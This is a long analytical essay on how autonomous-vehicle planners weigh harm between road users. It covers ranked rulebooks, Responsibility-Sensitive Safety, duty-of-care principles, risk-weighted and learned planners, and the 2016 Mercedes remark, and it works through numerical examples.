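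For harm, Censi and colleagues suggest a rule that scores the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car still brakes when it cannot avoid a collision. This is cruder than an injury curve. A 75 kg passenger whose car hits a wall at 36 km/h loses 3,750 joules, and a pedestrian of the same weight whom the car hits at that speed gains about 3,400. If the rule counted energy gained and lost alike, the car would hit the pedestrian to spare the passenger, although the pedestrian is much more likely to be seriously hurt. Censi and colleagues call their examples illustrative.

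A rulebook is a set of such rules with a ranking, which may leave some pairs unranked. If $r(x)$ is the violation score of outcome $x$ on rule $r$, then $x$ is at least as good as $y$ when

$$\text{for every } r \text{ with } r(x) > r(y), \text{ there is a higher-ranked } r' \text{ with } r'(x) < r'(y)$$

The car may choose an outcome that is worse on one rule only if it is better on a more important one. Suppose a car is going too fast to stop for an obstacle, but the oncoming lane, across a double solid line, is empty. The car crosses the line if the rule against collisions ranks above the rule against crossing, and hits the obstacle if the programmers reverse that order.

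The order of the rules matters in calmer traffic too. Censi and colleagues used their research car to plan a path past a stationary vehicle. When lane-keeping ranked above clearance, the car stayed in its lane and left less than the minimum gap. When the order was reversed, it crossed the lane boundary to leave enough room. If the stationary vehicle were a cyclist, the order of these two rules would determine how much of the risk she bore.

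An engineer can rank people in the same way. Li and Okhrin describe a controller, published by Wang and colleagues in 2020, that ranks road users and reduces their collision risks in that order. If a strict ranking put a cyclist ahead of a passenger, the car would cut the cyclist's risk from 1.1 to 1.0 per cent even if that raised the passenger's from 1 to 50 per cent.

nuTonomy's software had about 15 rules in 2019. Censi and colleagues estimated that complete coverage of the road rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals. They think national or global regulation should fix the priorities that concern safety and liability, after a public debate, and leave the details to manufacturers. The mathematics suits this arrangement. They prove that a company can rank two previously unranked rules, or add a new rule at the bottom,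 without reversing any preference that the regulator's rulebook already contains.

### A tiny risk and a row of parked cars

Suppose a car's first priority is to avoid injury and its second is to avoid property damage. One trajectory has a one-in-a-million chance of seriously injuring a cyclist. The other endangers nobody but is certain to do £20,000 of damage to a row of parked cars. A car that follows the priorities strictly will hit the parked cars every time. Over a million such occasions, the fleet would do £20 billion of damage to prevent one serious injury, while spending that money on safer junctions would prevent far more.

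Germany's Ethics Commission puts people above property. This ranking is convincing when the danger to a person is substantial, but less so when it is tiny, because drivers routinely accept risks of one in a million, often just to arrive sooner.

Taken literally, a strict order also makes its lower levels useless. Two trajectories almost never have exactly the same estimated risk, and even a difference in the ninth decimal place is enough to decide between them, so the rules about property, traffic law and comfort almost never affect the choice.

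The obvious repair is to treat nearly equal risks as equal, but this can make the planner go round in circles. Suppose it ignores any difference in risk below 10 in a million and then prefers the cheaper trajectory:

| Trajectory | Chance of serious injury | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 in a million | £3,000 |
| B | 6 in a million | £2,000 |
| C | 12 in a million | £1,000 |

The planner ranks B above A because their risks count as equal and B has a lower cost. It ranks C above B for the same reason. But it ranks A above C because their risks differ by 12 in a million, which is too much to ignore. Each trajectory therefore ranks below one of the others.

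Fixed risk bands avoid the circle. If every risk below 10 in a million counts as zero, A and B tie, C is worse than both, and the car takes B. However, the bands create a new abrupt cutoff, where the car ignores a risk of 9.9 in a million and treats a risk of 10.1 as outweighing any amount of damage.

Engineers continue to work on strict priority rankings despite these problems. *Lexicographic Descent* (2024) describes how to convert a fully ranked rulebook into a single adjustable formula that optimisation software can handle. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) combines strict priorities with a formal language for rules about events over time.

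### Rules that may bend

A more common way to protect an important rule is to make it a constraint, which removes every trajectory that breaks the rule. If breaking the rule only adds a penalty to a trajectory's score, a large enough advantage on other criteria can outweigh that penalty.

Suppose a van has broken down in the car's lane, beside a solid line, and the oncoming lane is empty. If the line is a constraint, the car waits until somebody moves the van. If crossing the line carries a penalty of 60 points and each second of delay a penalty of one, the car crosses once the expected wait exceeds a minute. This seems sensible for a solid line but much less attractive for collisions, because if the penalty for a collision is 10,000 points, the car would accept a 1 per cent chance of one to save 100 seconds.

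Gerdes and Thornton recommend roughly this division in a chapter of the book *Autonomes Fahren*. They would treat collision avoidance as a duty and traffic law as something the car can weigh. They argue that human drivers apply traffic law rather flexibly, so cars that followed it rigidly might slow everyone down and lose public support.

In a dilemma, every trajectory breaks the constraint, so a program that removes all trajectories that break it has none left to follow. Engineers therefore often use soft constraints, which hold as long as some trajectory satisfies them and become very large penalties when none does. Censi and colleagues avoid the problem by never ruling out an outcome. Either way, the constraint protects people only while there is an alternative, and in a dilemma the choice depends on the size of the penalties or the order of the rules.

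In *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, Gerdes and Thornton warn that making some penalties orders of magnitude larger than others can replace a strict priority only to an extent. One reason is that small numerical errors become too important. If a collision counts a billion times as much as a jolt to the passenger, a tiny error in the estimated chance of a collision outweighs any difference in comfort between the planner's options.

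### "Do not cause the crash"

Every method so far needs a measure of harm. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) uses a measure of responsibility instead. The three work at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, and call their model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It rests on five common-sense rules: do not hit the car in front, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on your right of way, take care where you cannot see, and avoid an accident if you can without causing another.

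The model turns each rule into mathematics. For a car that follows another in the same direction, the smallest safe gap is

$$d_{\min} = v_r\,\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}$$

or zero if that comes out negative. Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the worst within set limits. The rear car is still accelerating at $a$ while it responds, then brakes at no less than $b_r$, while the front car brakes at up to $b_f$.

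Suppose both cars are doing 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), the response time is 0.5 seconds, $a$ is 2 m/s², $b_r$ is 4 and $b_f$ is 8. The four terms are 6.9, 0.3, 27.7 and 12.1 metres, and the first three minus the last give a safe gap of about 23 metres. The result depends heavily on the assumed braking:

| Assumption about braking | Safe gap at 50 km/h |
|---|---|
| Both cars brake at 8 m/s² | 9 m |
| Rear car at least 4 m/s², front car at most 8 m/s² | 23 m |
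| Rear car at least 4 m/s², front car may stop dead | 35 m |

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say regulators should set these numbers, because the numbers determine what a driver may reasonably assume about others. A very cautious assumption would stop traffic from flowing normally.

When the gap becomes too small, the rear car must brake at no less than $b_r$ until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. This provably prevents it from hitting the car in front, as long as that car does not reverse or brake harder than $b_f$. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirms the result for cars following one another, using a computer program that checks mathematical proofs. If every road user kept to all the rules, there would be no collisions. But no car can guarantee this alone. For example, a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway cannot stop the cars beside it from steering into it.

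RSS avoids most of the disputes about harm. The planner checks its duty towards each road user separately. It needs no injury curve, and it never compares a pedestrian with a passenger or a broken leg with a death.

However, the model gives little guidance once somebody else has made a collision unavoidable. In one of the authors' examples, a pedestrian at a crossing has a red light, and the approaching car may drive at normal speed. If she steps out when the car is too close to stop, the car "is not responsible". The model's definitions require it to brake at no less than $b_r$, but if $b_r$ is 4 m/s², a car could comply and still hit her much harder than necessary. If she is 10 metres away and the car is doing 50 km/h, braking instantly at 4 m/s² means it hits her at 38 km/h, compared with 21 km/h at 8 m/s². The chance of a serious injury is about three times as high at the faster impact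 speed.

Ranking collisions by blame can also lead a car to choose the worse one. Censi and colleagues gave their planner false detections of two vehicles appearing about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both approaching slowly. The car was doing 34 km/h and could not brake hard enough to stop. When all collisions counted equally, it swerved into the opposite lane, where the longer path gave it more room to slow down. When avoiding collisions that it would cause took priority over avoiding those caused by others, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle coming the wrong way.

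The difference in speed was probably small in that experiment, but the same order of priorities could do serious harm. Suppose a child runs into the road and an automated car can avoid her only by scraping a parked car. The scrape would be the automated car's fault and the collision with the child would not, so it hits the child unless a separate rule puts people above property. Read literally, the last rule of RSS does not protect her either, because scraping the parked car would cause another accident. *Blameless and Optimal Control under Prioritized Safety Constraints* (2023), which uses a rocket landing as its example, also finds a trade-off between the best result and a blameless one.

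### Braking and nothing else

Davnall's rule, to brake hard and stay in the lane, is the simplest. The car needs to detect only that something is in its way. The dark shape on the pavement makes no difference, so the jump between 0.49 and 0.51 disappears. The rule also makes the car predictable and keeps the danger with the people who were already in its path or behind it.

The rule adds little harm at city speeds but more on fast roads. Suppose an automated car is doing 100 km/h and someone is standing in its lane 40 metres ahead, beside a broken-down car. The next lane is empty. If the automated car brakes instantly at 8 m/s², it hits the person at 41 km/h, with a 22 per cent chance of serious injury by the German curve. If it instead steers with a fairly gentle sideways acceleration of 3 m/s², it moves the necessary 1.2 metres sideways within about 25 metres, and nobody gets hurt.

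A human driver in California could not defend following a rule against ever leaving the lane. Under the state's jury instructions, which cite a 1959 court case, the ordinary care that drivers owe includes swerving if that would be a reasonable way to avoid a collision. A better rule would let the car leave its lane when its sensors have found the space it would enter clear.

### The duty that human drivers owe

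D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022), in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*, derive almost exactly that version from American law. They treat driving as a social contract in which each road user owes the others a duty of care, meaning reasonable care not to harm them. Their principles form a short list of priorities:

- The car keeps its duty of care to every road user, and may not breach the duty it owes one person to resolve a conflict with another.
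- It may break a traffic rule if this is necessary to avoid or lessen an imminent collision, if following the rule would do greater harm, and if nobody else's duty of care suffers.
- Otherwise it follows explicit traffic rules, and interprets vague ones in favour of keeping traffic moving if the risk is reasonable.

To put this into a planner, they give the car a minimum distance to keep from each road user, which depends on speed, road surface and the kind of road user. If a pedestrian suddenly enters a two-lane road with a double yellow line and the oncoming lane is empty, the car crosses the line. If another vehicle is coming and would come within its minimum distance, the car brakes in its lane and may hit the pedestrian.

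Courts support the exception for emergencies. American law recognises a defence of necessity for people who break a rule to prevent a greater and imminent harm, and a Texas court has held that leaving a lane to avoid a fallen branch or a stray cyclist is not an offence. When there is no emergency, D'Amato and colleagues are stricter than Gerdes and Thornton, although Gerdes co-wrote both works. Under their approach, the car in Suryana and colleagues' example would have to stay behind a cyclist going at half its speed if the law plainly forbids crossing the double line. D'Amato and colleagues want developers to ask regulators to change a bad rule rather than let each company decide which laws to obey.

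The strongest argument for the proposal is that it protects people who have nothing to do with the emergency. An oncoming driver can rely on automated cars not to swerve into her, even if their software calculates that doing so would reduce the total harm. Such calculations are often wrong, and she never agreed to be included in them.

But D'Amato and colleagues interpret harm as any collision, regardless of severity. Suppose that crossing the line would bring the car slightly inside the oncoming vehicle's minimum distance, with a 1 per cent chance of brushing its mirror. The car must then stay in its lane, even if it is certain to hit the pedestrian at 40 km/h. It must also stay if five pedestrians are in the road. Foot's tram driver, by contrast, should steer towards the one man. D'Amato and colleagues knowingly reject comparing numbers in this way, citing Thomson's view that rights come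 before utility. Many people would accept this when the swerve would probably kill the oncoming driver, but surely fewer would accept it when the swerve would risk only a damaged mirror.

Engineers could shrink the minimum distance to allow the pass, and D'Amato and colleagues warn that too large a distance can rule out useful evasive maneuvers. But whoever chooses the distance then decides how much risk the oncoming driver has to accept for the pedestrian, and the principles were meant to avoid weighing one person against another in this way.

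The principles leave two further cases unresolved. If two pedestrians step out from opposite sides and the car can miss only one, both are already part of the emergency, so the duty to uninvolved people does not help to choose between them. The principles also do not mention passengers, so they do not settle whether a car should drive into a shallow ditch to save a pedestrian. In *Vehicle Automation and the Duty to Act*, Goodall (2014) asks more generally whether a car should expose itself and its passengers to a small risk to protect others from an equal or greater one.

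For these reasons, D'Amato and colleagues seem too confident when they say that developers can simply translate the principles into engineering requirements, without "endless philosophical debate". The translation depends on what counts as reasonable, and *Being good (at driving)* (Fraade-Blanar, Favarò and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers have been trying to define good driving for over a century.

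### Rules nobody thought to write

Explicit rules are much easier to check than a record of miles driven. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate that proving a fatality rate of one per billion hours on the road would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and that engineers would have to start again after changing a single line of the planning code. With a rulebook, a regulator can read the priorities before the car goes on sale. After a crash, an investigator can find out which rule led to the manoeuvre and rerun the situation with that rule changed.

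A proof about following distances does not cover a car whose cameras have missed the pedestrian. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) points out that RSS does not state its rules in formal logic, so nobody can work out mechanically what follows from them, and it supplies a logic of obligation and permission for doing so. Bi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving*, object more broadly that such models are clear to operate but leave little room for other values.

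The greater weakness is in situations that the programmers did not foresee. In San Francisco, the Cruise taxi dragged a woman along the road because a fixed rule required it to clear the lane after a minor collision. Decision trees are especially vulnerable because they can respond only to what their questions cover. A ranking of outcomes works better, although the taxi would still have had to detect the woman. Dragging a 75 kg person at 11 km/h gives her body about 350 joules of kinetic energy, so a rulebook that put limiting that energy first would have ranked staying still above clearing the lane, even if nobody had imagined the case.

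Cruise could instead have written a rule that the car stays put after any collision until a person has checked around it. That would have spared the woman further injury. But the rule would also keep a car on a level crossing with a train approaching, so it needs an exception for level crossings, and another for a car on fire.

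## Can the choice be left to weighted risk or learned behaviour?

A planner that weighs risks needs no special exception for a level crossing or a burning car, as long as it can estimate the danger of staying put. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (Goodall, 2020) describes a simple planner of this kind, which Google patented in 2015. In the patent's example, an automated car has stopped behind a large lorry that blocks its view of the traffic light, and it could move into the left lane to see better. Being hit by an oncoming vehicle has a penalty of 20,000 and a probability of 0.01 per cent, so the expected penalty is 2. If the car plans to turn right at the light, moving left is certain to interfere with the turn, which has a penalty of 50.

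The spoiled turn therefore counts 25 times as much as the danger of a crash. Weighting each harm by its probability keeps a car from wrecking a row of parked vehicles to spare a cyclist a one-in-a-million risk. But the same numbers make one collision as bad as 400 spoiled turns, which is a value judgement however accurate the probabilities are. The patent is an old example and doesn't show how Waymo's cars drive today.

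### How the Munich planner chooses

The planner by Geisslinger and colleagues, whose harm formula converts the physics of a collision into a number from 0 to 1, is the most fully described attempt to weigh risks between people. TUM (2023), the university where they built it, announced it as the first algorithm to distribute risk fairly instead of making an either/or choice. The planner repeats four steps:

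1. It generates many possible trajectories and works out the risk to each road user on each of them.
2. It sorts the trajectories into four validity levels, using checks such as whether the car can physically follow the path and whether the risk is acceptable.
3. It calculates a cost for every trajectory on the highest level that has any.
4. It follows the cheapest one for a single time step, then starts again.

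In the first step, a neural network predicts where each other road user will go. For each moment, it gives a most likely position and a bell-shaped spread of less likely positions around it. The probability of a collision is roughly the share of that spread that the car's outline would cover.

The second step includes a limit called the maximum acceptable risk. The planner may choose a trajectory above the limit only if none is below it. Suppose the limit is 1 in 100,000, overtaking a group of cyclists carries a risk of 3 in 100,000, and staying behind them carries a risk of 0.2 in 100,000. The car stays behind, however much time overtaking would save. If overtaking carried a risk of 0.9 in 100,000, the planner would weigh that risk against the time saved. When every trajectory is above the limit, the planner ignores comfort and travel time and compares only the risks.

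Geisslinger and colleagues leave the limit for society to decide, and point out that speed limits already imply one. A fleet can reach even a one-in-a-million limit very often. If each of Waymo's roughly 1.5 million monthly rides in California included one manoeuvre exactly at that limit, the harm model would predict one or two serious injuries a month.

The limit also depends on how the planner measures risk. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) compares the same trajectories by their average outcome, their worst outcome, and two measures that focus on the worse outcomes. One combination of measure and limit accepts any trajectory with at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of a collision, while a worst-case measure can reject a trajectory for a much smaller chance. The paper concludes that no trajectory is best under every measure and limit.

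### Four terms

If at least one trajectory is valid, its cost has three parts, for risk, comfort and progress. The risk part is

$$J_{\text{Risk}} = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M - w_B J_R$$

where each $w$ is a weight that somebody has to choose. For $n$ road users, with risk $R_i$ and possible harm $H_i$ for person $i$, the terms are:

- Total risk, $J_B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i R_i$. This is the average risk, and it is lowest when the sum of everyone's risks is lowest.
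- Equality, $J_E$. The planner takes the difference in risk between every possible pair of road users and averages these differences.
- Worst possible harm, $J_M = (\max_i H_i)^{\gamma}$. This is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer on the trajectory, however unlikely it is. The exponent $\gamma$ is at least 1 and makes the term smaller.
- Responsibility, $J_R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i r_i R_i$. This is a discount for the risk to people who helped to create the danger. The factor $r_i$ is 0 for someone with no responsibility and always stays below 1, so that nobody's risk counts for nothing.

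The last term of the preprint's equation is misprinted as $J_B$, which would cancel out the first term, but the text makes clear that $J_R$ is meant. Geisslinger's (2024) dissertation, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, has $J_R$ there and gives it its own weight.

The preprint also leaves out the division by $n$ in the responsibility term. If the formula is taken literally with three road users, a trajectory would rank better for endangering a pedestrian with an $r$ of 0.5. The formula would then favour steering towards her, which Geisslinger and colleagues plainly don't intend.

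The planner can assign responsibility on three grounds. It calculates the area each road user could reach without breaking a traffic rule, and someone hit outside that area may be responsible. Motor vehicles always get a small share of responsibility because of their mass. A driver who had more room to avoid the collision, such as one who runs into the car in front, also gets a share. How large the share should be for each kind of violation is still an open question. The planner also cannot determine from camera images whether a pedestrian ran into the road out of carelessness or because someone was chasing her.

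### One example, several answers

Suppose a car with one passenger can take either of two paths near a pedestrian and a cyclist. The figures are invented, and each product is a collision probability multiplied by a harm.

| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger's risk | 0 | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 |
| Pedestrian's risk | 0.24 × 0.5 = 0.12 | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 |
| Cyclist's risk | 0 | 0.08 × 0.5 = 0.04 |
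| Total-risk term | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Equality term | 0.08 | 0.013 |
| Worst possible harm | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Path A has the lower average risk but puts all of it on the pedestrian. Path B spreads a larger amount among three people. The worst possible harm is the same on both, so it doesn't affect the choice.

If the planner uses only the first two terms, it takes path A when the equality weight is less than 15 per cent of the total-risk weight, and path B when it is more. With equal weights it takes path B. Geisslinger's dissertation uses weights from a survey, 0.53 for total risk, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for worst harm. With these the planner also takes path B, since 0.12 is about 23 per cent of 0.53.

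Suppose the pedestrian crossed on a red light and the planner gives her an $r$ of 0.5. Her risk then counts half as much in the total, and the tipping point rises from 15 to about 33 per cent. With the survey's weights, the car switches to path A, and the pedestrian bears all the risk.

Even the exponent $\gamma$ can change which path the car takes. Suppose path A instead gives the pedestrian a 0.3 chance of a harm of 0.4, which leaves her risk at 0.12, and the first three terms have equal weights, with no discount for responsibility. If $\gamma$ is 3, path A has the lower weighted total (0.184 against 0.188), so the car takes A. If $\gamma$ is 4, path B has the lower total (0.126 against 0.146), so it takes B. Geisslinger sets the exponent by experiment, to bring its term into roughly the same range as the others, but this choice affects who gets hurt as much as the weights do.

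The planner still makes an either/or choice, because the car can follow only one path. The formula shows the reasons for the choice, and people can debate a weight of 0.12 more easily than a programmer's intuition. But they would also have to agree on the exponent and the responsibility factors.

### Two thousand simulated scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues ran their planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios from Europe, the United States and China, some recorded in real traffic and others designed to be dangerous. They weighted the terms equally and compared their planner with two others. The "selfish" planner minimised only the risk to its own car, and the "standard" planner ignored risk.

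Both planners that considered risk were safer for everybody than the standard one. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, the ethical planner kept its own car about as safe as the selfish planner did and lowered the risk to other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists. But in the collisions that occurred in the simulation, the two planners caused similar harm to people outside the car, which Geisslinger and colleagues attribute partly to the small number of accidents.

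Geisslinger's dissertation repeats the test with the survey's weights and adds three planners that each use a single term. The table shows the total harm from the collisions, roughly the expected number of people seriously injured.

| Planner | Own car | Everyone else | Of these, vulnerable road users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
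| Worst harm only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| All three, survey weights | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| No risk term | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |

Compared with the selfish planner, the combined planner more than halves the harm to vulnerable road users but increases the harm to its own passengers by about half a serious injury. Harm to people in other vehicles, calculated by subtracting the table's figure for vulnerable road users from its figure for everyone outside the car, rises from 3.16 with the selfish planner to 4.23 with the combined one. This is a larger increase than the one for the car's own passengers.

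Most of the benefit seems to come from minimising total risk. Adding terms for equality and worst harm lowers the harm to vulnerable road users by 0.08 and raises the total by 0.31. Differences that small could be due to chance. The worst-harm term does badly on its own because it avoids a remote chance of a terrible collision even when doing so makes a milder one much more likely.

Nobody tested the responsibility term, because the simulated traffic followed fixed paths and didn't react to the car. Another vehicle might slowly drive into the back of it where a real driver would have braked. Asking who else was responsible made no sense when the car alone had to avoid every collision. The scenarios are also much harder than ordinary traffic. In a 2023 competition based on the same collection, the winning programs solved between 36 and 50 per cent of them.

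When Wei and Wang reran the original planner, its total harm was 22.35, about 50 per cent higher than in the dissertation. It completed 70.7 per cent of the scenarios, while their modified version completed 77.95 per cent. The absolute figures evidently depend heavily on the settings, so they are a poor guide to how many people such a car would injure on a real road.

Geisslinger reports that somebody watching a single scenario would hardly notice the difference between the selfish and ethical planners, since their paths are usually close together. In a few scenarios, though, planners with different terms would be more than ten metres apart after two seconds. He thinks these scenarios are the most interesting ethically. They would also make good test cases for a regulator.

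Tolksdorf and colleagues tested a different way to include other people. Their car also estimates the risk of its manoeuvre from other road users' perspective, allowing for their uncertainty about what it will do. In 683 simulated scenarios, a car that balanced both perspectives took on 7.5 to 8.7 per cent more risk than one that used only its own, while the risk to each of the others fell by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. A car that used only the others' perspective did worst overall, because it took on so much risk itself. The researchers had to set the others' uncertainty by hand, and the traffic in this simulation didn't react either.

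### Training a car with a risk limit

A car can learn how to drive beforehand instead of scoring trajectories while it drives. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions in a simulator, receives a reward or penalty for the results, and gradually changes its behaviour to increase its reward. Safe reinforcement learning also tallies danger separately, and the program must get as much reward as possible while keeping the average danger per trip below a limit.

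During training, the program maximises

$$\text{reward} - \lambda\,(\text{cost} - \text{limit})$$

where $\lambda$ is a penalty that goes up while the cost is over the limit and down when it is under. Engineers don't have to guess in advance how much reward a unit of danger is worth, because training finds the exchange rate that meets the limit.

Li and Okhrin trained such a program, called EthicAR, on 1,300 traffic scenes that Waymo had recorded in American cities. Their cost function used the first three terms of the Munich planner and left out responsibility. Dangerous moments are so rare in ordinary traffic that the program at first learned little from them, so they stored its experiences and trained it more often on those it had predicted badly.

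They then tested it on 75 new scenes. These are the average risks with the strictest limit:

| What the cost covered in training | Risk to the car | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|
| No risk cost | 0.082 | 0.398 |
| The car only | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| Everyone | 0.029 | 0.071 |

In one scene, the car is behind a cyclist on a two-way road with dense oncoming traffic. The program without a risk cost tries to squeeze past her, while EthicAR stays behind.

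Li and Okhrin conclude that a car that accounts for risk to others also becomes safer itself. This was true with two of the three limits they tried, but with the loosest limit, the selfish version had the lower risk to its own car, at 0.025 against 0.031. The reported difference between the two versions in risk to others is also much smaller than the variation between scenes.

Training quality mattered at least as much as whose risk the car counted. Without the extra practice on difficult moments, the version that counted everyone's risk exposed others to a risk of 0.165, more than the fully trained selfish version did. A regulator who checked only that a company had trained its car to count everyone's risk would miss this.

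The reward contains moral choices too. EthicAR gains 25 points for reaching its destination and loses 10 for hitting a vehicle or 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. By these numbers alone, rushing past a pedestrian would score better than waiting for ever as long as the chance of hitting her was below 62.5 per cent. The cost limit is meant to prevent such trade-offs.

But the limit applies to an average. If the limit is 1.0, a car can make 99 trips with a cost of 0.5 each and one with a cost of 50 and still comply. The Munich planner's limit applies to each trajectory.

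Li and Okhrin assume that the car's perception is reliable, which it wasn't in Tempe. They also calculate the risk to pedestrians and cyclists from the paths they actually took, with some random error added. A car on the road can't know where people will go in the next two seconds, so its estimates would be worse.

### Learning from two people's preferences

EthicAR's designers still had to write down a formula for danger. Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethical Decision Head*, tried to learn the values from people instead, with a method that AI companies use to train chatbots. People compare two responses and say which is better, a "reward model" learns to predict their answers, and the program then trains against the reward model. If it gives two responses the scores $s_1$ and $s_2$, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

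$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_1 - s_2)}}$$

The Ethical Decision Head takes over when braking can no longer prevent a collision. It can stay on course, swerve left or swerve right, but it can't choose to brake, even to make the collision less severe. The researchers wrote 200 such emergencies, each described by 40 numbers, and used 160 for training and 40 for testing. Two people with no training in ethics judged which of two outcomes was more ethical.

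Mbrice and colleagues then checked how often the program chose the action that would injure the fewest pedestrians. After training with human preferences, it did so in 42.5 per cent of the test cases. When it was trained instead on a reward that the engineers had written, its accuracy peaked at 90.3 per cent. The researchers think the two people who gave the preferences had rewarded actions that sacrificed the car, and that the program had learned this from them. They suggest that the method teaches ethics "as humans live it".

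The results don't support such a large conclusion. Swerving left was the right answer in 100 of the 200 emergencies, yet the program trained on human preferences never swerved left. A preference for self-sacrifice doesn't obviously explain why a car would swerve right but not left. A graph caption in the paper gives a more ordinary explanation, that the reward model had overfitted, meaning it had learned chance features of its small set of examples instead of a general pattern. With only two people judging, nobody could separate their values from their mistakes, and Mbrice and colleagues accept that the finding may not apply to anyone else.

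The 90.3 per cent is also less impressive than it looks, because the 40 numbers include a count of the pedestrians in each of the three directions. One line of ordinary code that picked the smallest of those counts would do better than the trained network, and anybody could read it. But the experiment does show that when a program trained on preferences behaves unexpectedly, its designers may be unable to tell whether it has learned a value they dislike or has failed to learn anything.

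### Asking a language model

A third group of planners uses large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Software describes the traffic in words, and the model outputs a driving action and the reasons for it. DriveReg also looks up traffic regulations, and KnowVal adds learned value preferences. Bi and colleagues built a planner guided by Confucian ethics.

They used a language model to extract keywords from 131 classical texts, then reduced these by hand to ten principles, including benevolence, propriety and moderation. Because these principles don't specify when a car should change lanes, they also prepared 135 worked examples, each with a traffic situation, the relevant principles, the reasoning and an action. As the car drives, the system finds the three examples in which the vehicles' positions and speeds are most similar to the current ones, and gives them to the model before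 it chooses an action.

In a motorway simulator, the car made 30 decisions, one per simulated second, without a collision in 93, 86 and 72 per cent of runs as the traffic became harder. The best rival systems managed 85, 63.5 and 47 per cent. With the same examples but no Confucian principles, the car succeeded in 85.5, 77 and 67 per cent of runs, so the principles seem to have helped. Bi and colleagues also tried plain instructions to drive cautiously. These did just as well in the easiest traffic but fell to 55 per cent in the hardest, perhaps because a car that rarely changes lane can't escape danger.

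This is a long way from a usable car. In the hardest traffic, more than a quarter of the half-minute drives ended in a crash. Each decision took about 20 seconds to compute, during which a car at 100 km/h travels more than 500 metres. The tests involved only vehicles on a motorway, so a higher success rate shows only that the car crashed less, not whether benevolence would lead it to protect a pedestrian over its passenger.

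One advantage of a planner that works in words is that a member of the public could read all 135 examples in an afternoon and object to one of them, which is hardly possible with a neural network's numbers. But the model's stated reasons may not be what produced its action, and it may not apply an example as the people who approved it expected.

### Where the priorities go in an end-to-end network

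The networks now driving on public roads raise the same problem on a much larger scale. An end-to-end network such as Tesla's learns largely by copying human drivers, and it may have no cost function where an inspector could look up the weight given to pedestrians.

Suppose half the drivers in the training videos leave a cyclist 1.5 metres and half leave 0.7. A network that learns to match them as closely as possible on average will leave about 1.1 metres. If the engineers remove every video with a gap below a metre, a network trained on the rest will leave 1.5. The number 1.1 appears nowhere in the code. The nearest thing to a rule is the instruction that selects the videos, so an inspector who wants to know how the company treats cyclists would have to look at that.

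Emergencies are even harder because training data contains so few of them. A network that copies people may learn their panicked swerves along with their good habits, or do something no driver in the data ever did. The company has still settled how the car will respond before the emergency, but possibly no one knows what that response will be.

Tesla presents learned values as an advantage. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads its AI work, argued in October 2025 that human values are very hard to write as code and easier to learn from data. He gave the example of a car that can either drive through a large puddle or briefly use an empty oncoming lane, and compared such everyday choices to miniature trolley problems. He is probably right that nobody could list every such choice. But drivers don't always do what they think is right, and many pass cyclists too closely, for example.

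Waymo described a mixed design in December 2025. It also trains a large model end to end, from sensor data to trajectories, but the model keeps an explicit representation of objects and lanes, and separate onboard software checks the trajectories it proposes. Wayve, a London company that supplies driving software to carmakers, relies on end-to-end learning too, and has published research models that generate comments on their own driving. As with Bi and colleagues' system, these comments may sound sensible without giving the real reason for what the car did. None of the three companies appears to have published how its software weights a passenger's injury relative to a pedestrian's.

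A separate check of the kind Waymo describes would let a company hard-code some ethics. The network could propose trajectories, and ordinary software could reject any that exceed a maximum acceptable risk. The check wouldn't affect how the network divides risk below that limit, where nearly all driving takes place.

Inspectors could still measure that division from outside. They could put the network in a simulator, place a cyclist on one side and a lorry on the other, and record where it drives. Suppose that moving ten centimetres further from the cyclist would lower her risk by four in a billion and raise the passenger's by one in a billion, and the car consistently keeps its position in the lane. It is driving as if the passenger's injury counted at least four times as much as hers, whether or not anyone at the company chose that number.

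## Should the car protect its passengers or the people outside?

A car that drives as if its passenger's injury counted four times as much as a cyclist's puts its passenger first, even if nobody at the company decided that it should. In 2016 a manager at Mercedes-Benz appeared to openly recommend putting passengers first.

### The Mercedes answer

Christoph von Hugo, who managed driver assistance and active safety at Mercedes, told *Car and Driver* at the Paris Motor Show what the company's future Level 4 and 5 cars should do if they could not save everyone: "Save the one in the car." Morris (2016), in *Mercedes-Benz's Self-Driving Cars Would Choose Passenger Lives Over Bystanders*, reports his reasoning that sacrificing the car could save the people in front of it, but nobody knows what will happen to them afterwards, "so you save the ones you know you can save".

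Daimler, the parent company, soon disowned the remark and claimed that the press had misquoted him. It said that "neither programmers nor automated systems are entitled to weigh the value of human lives", that it had made no decision in favour of occupants, and that German law forbids choosing one person over another. The full statement appears in Jalopnik's *Now Mercedes Says Its Driverless Cars Won't Run Over Pedestrians*.

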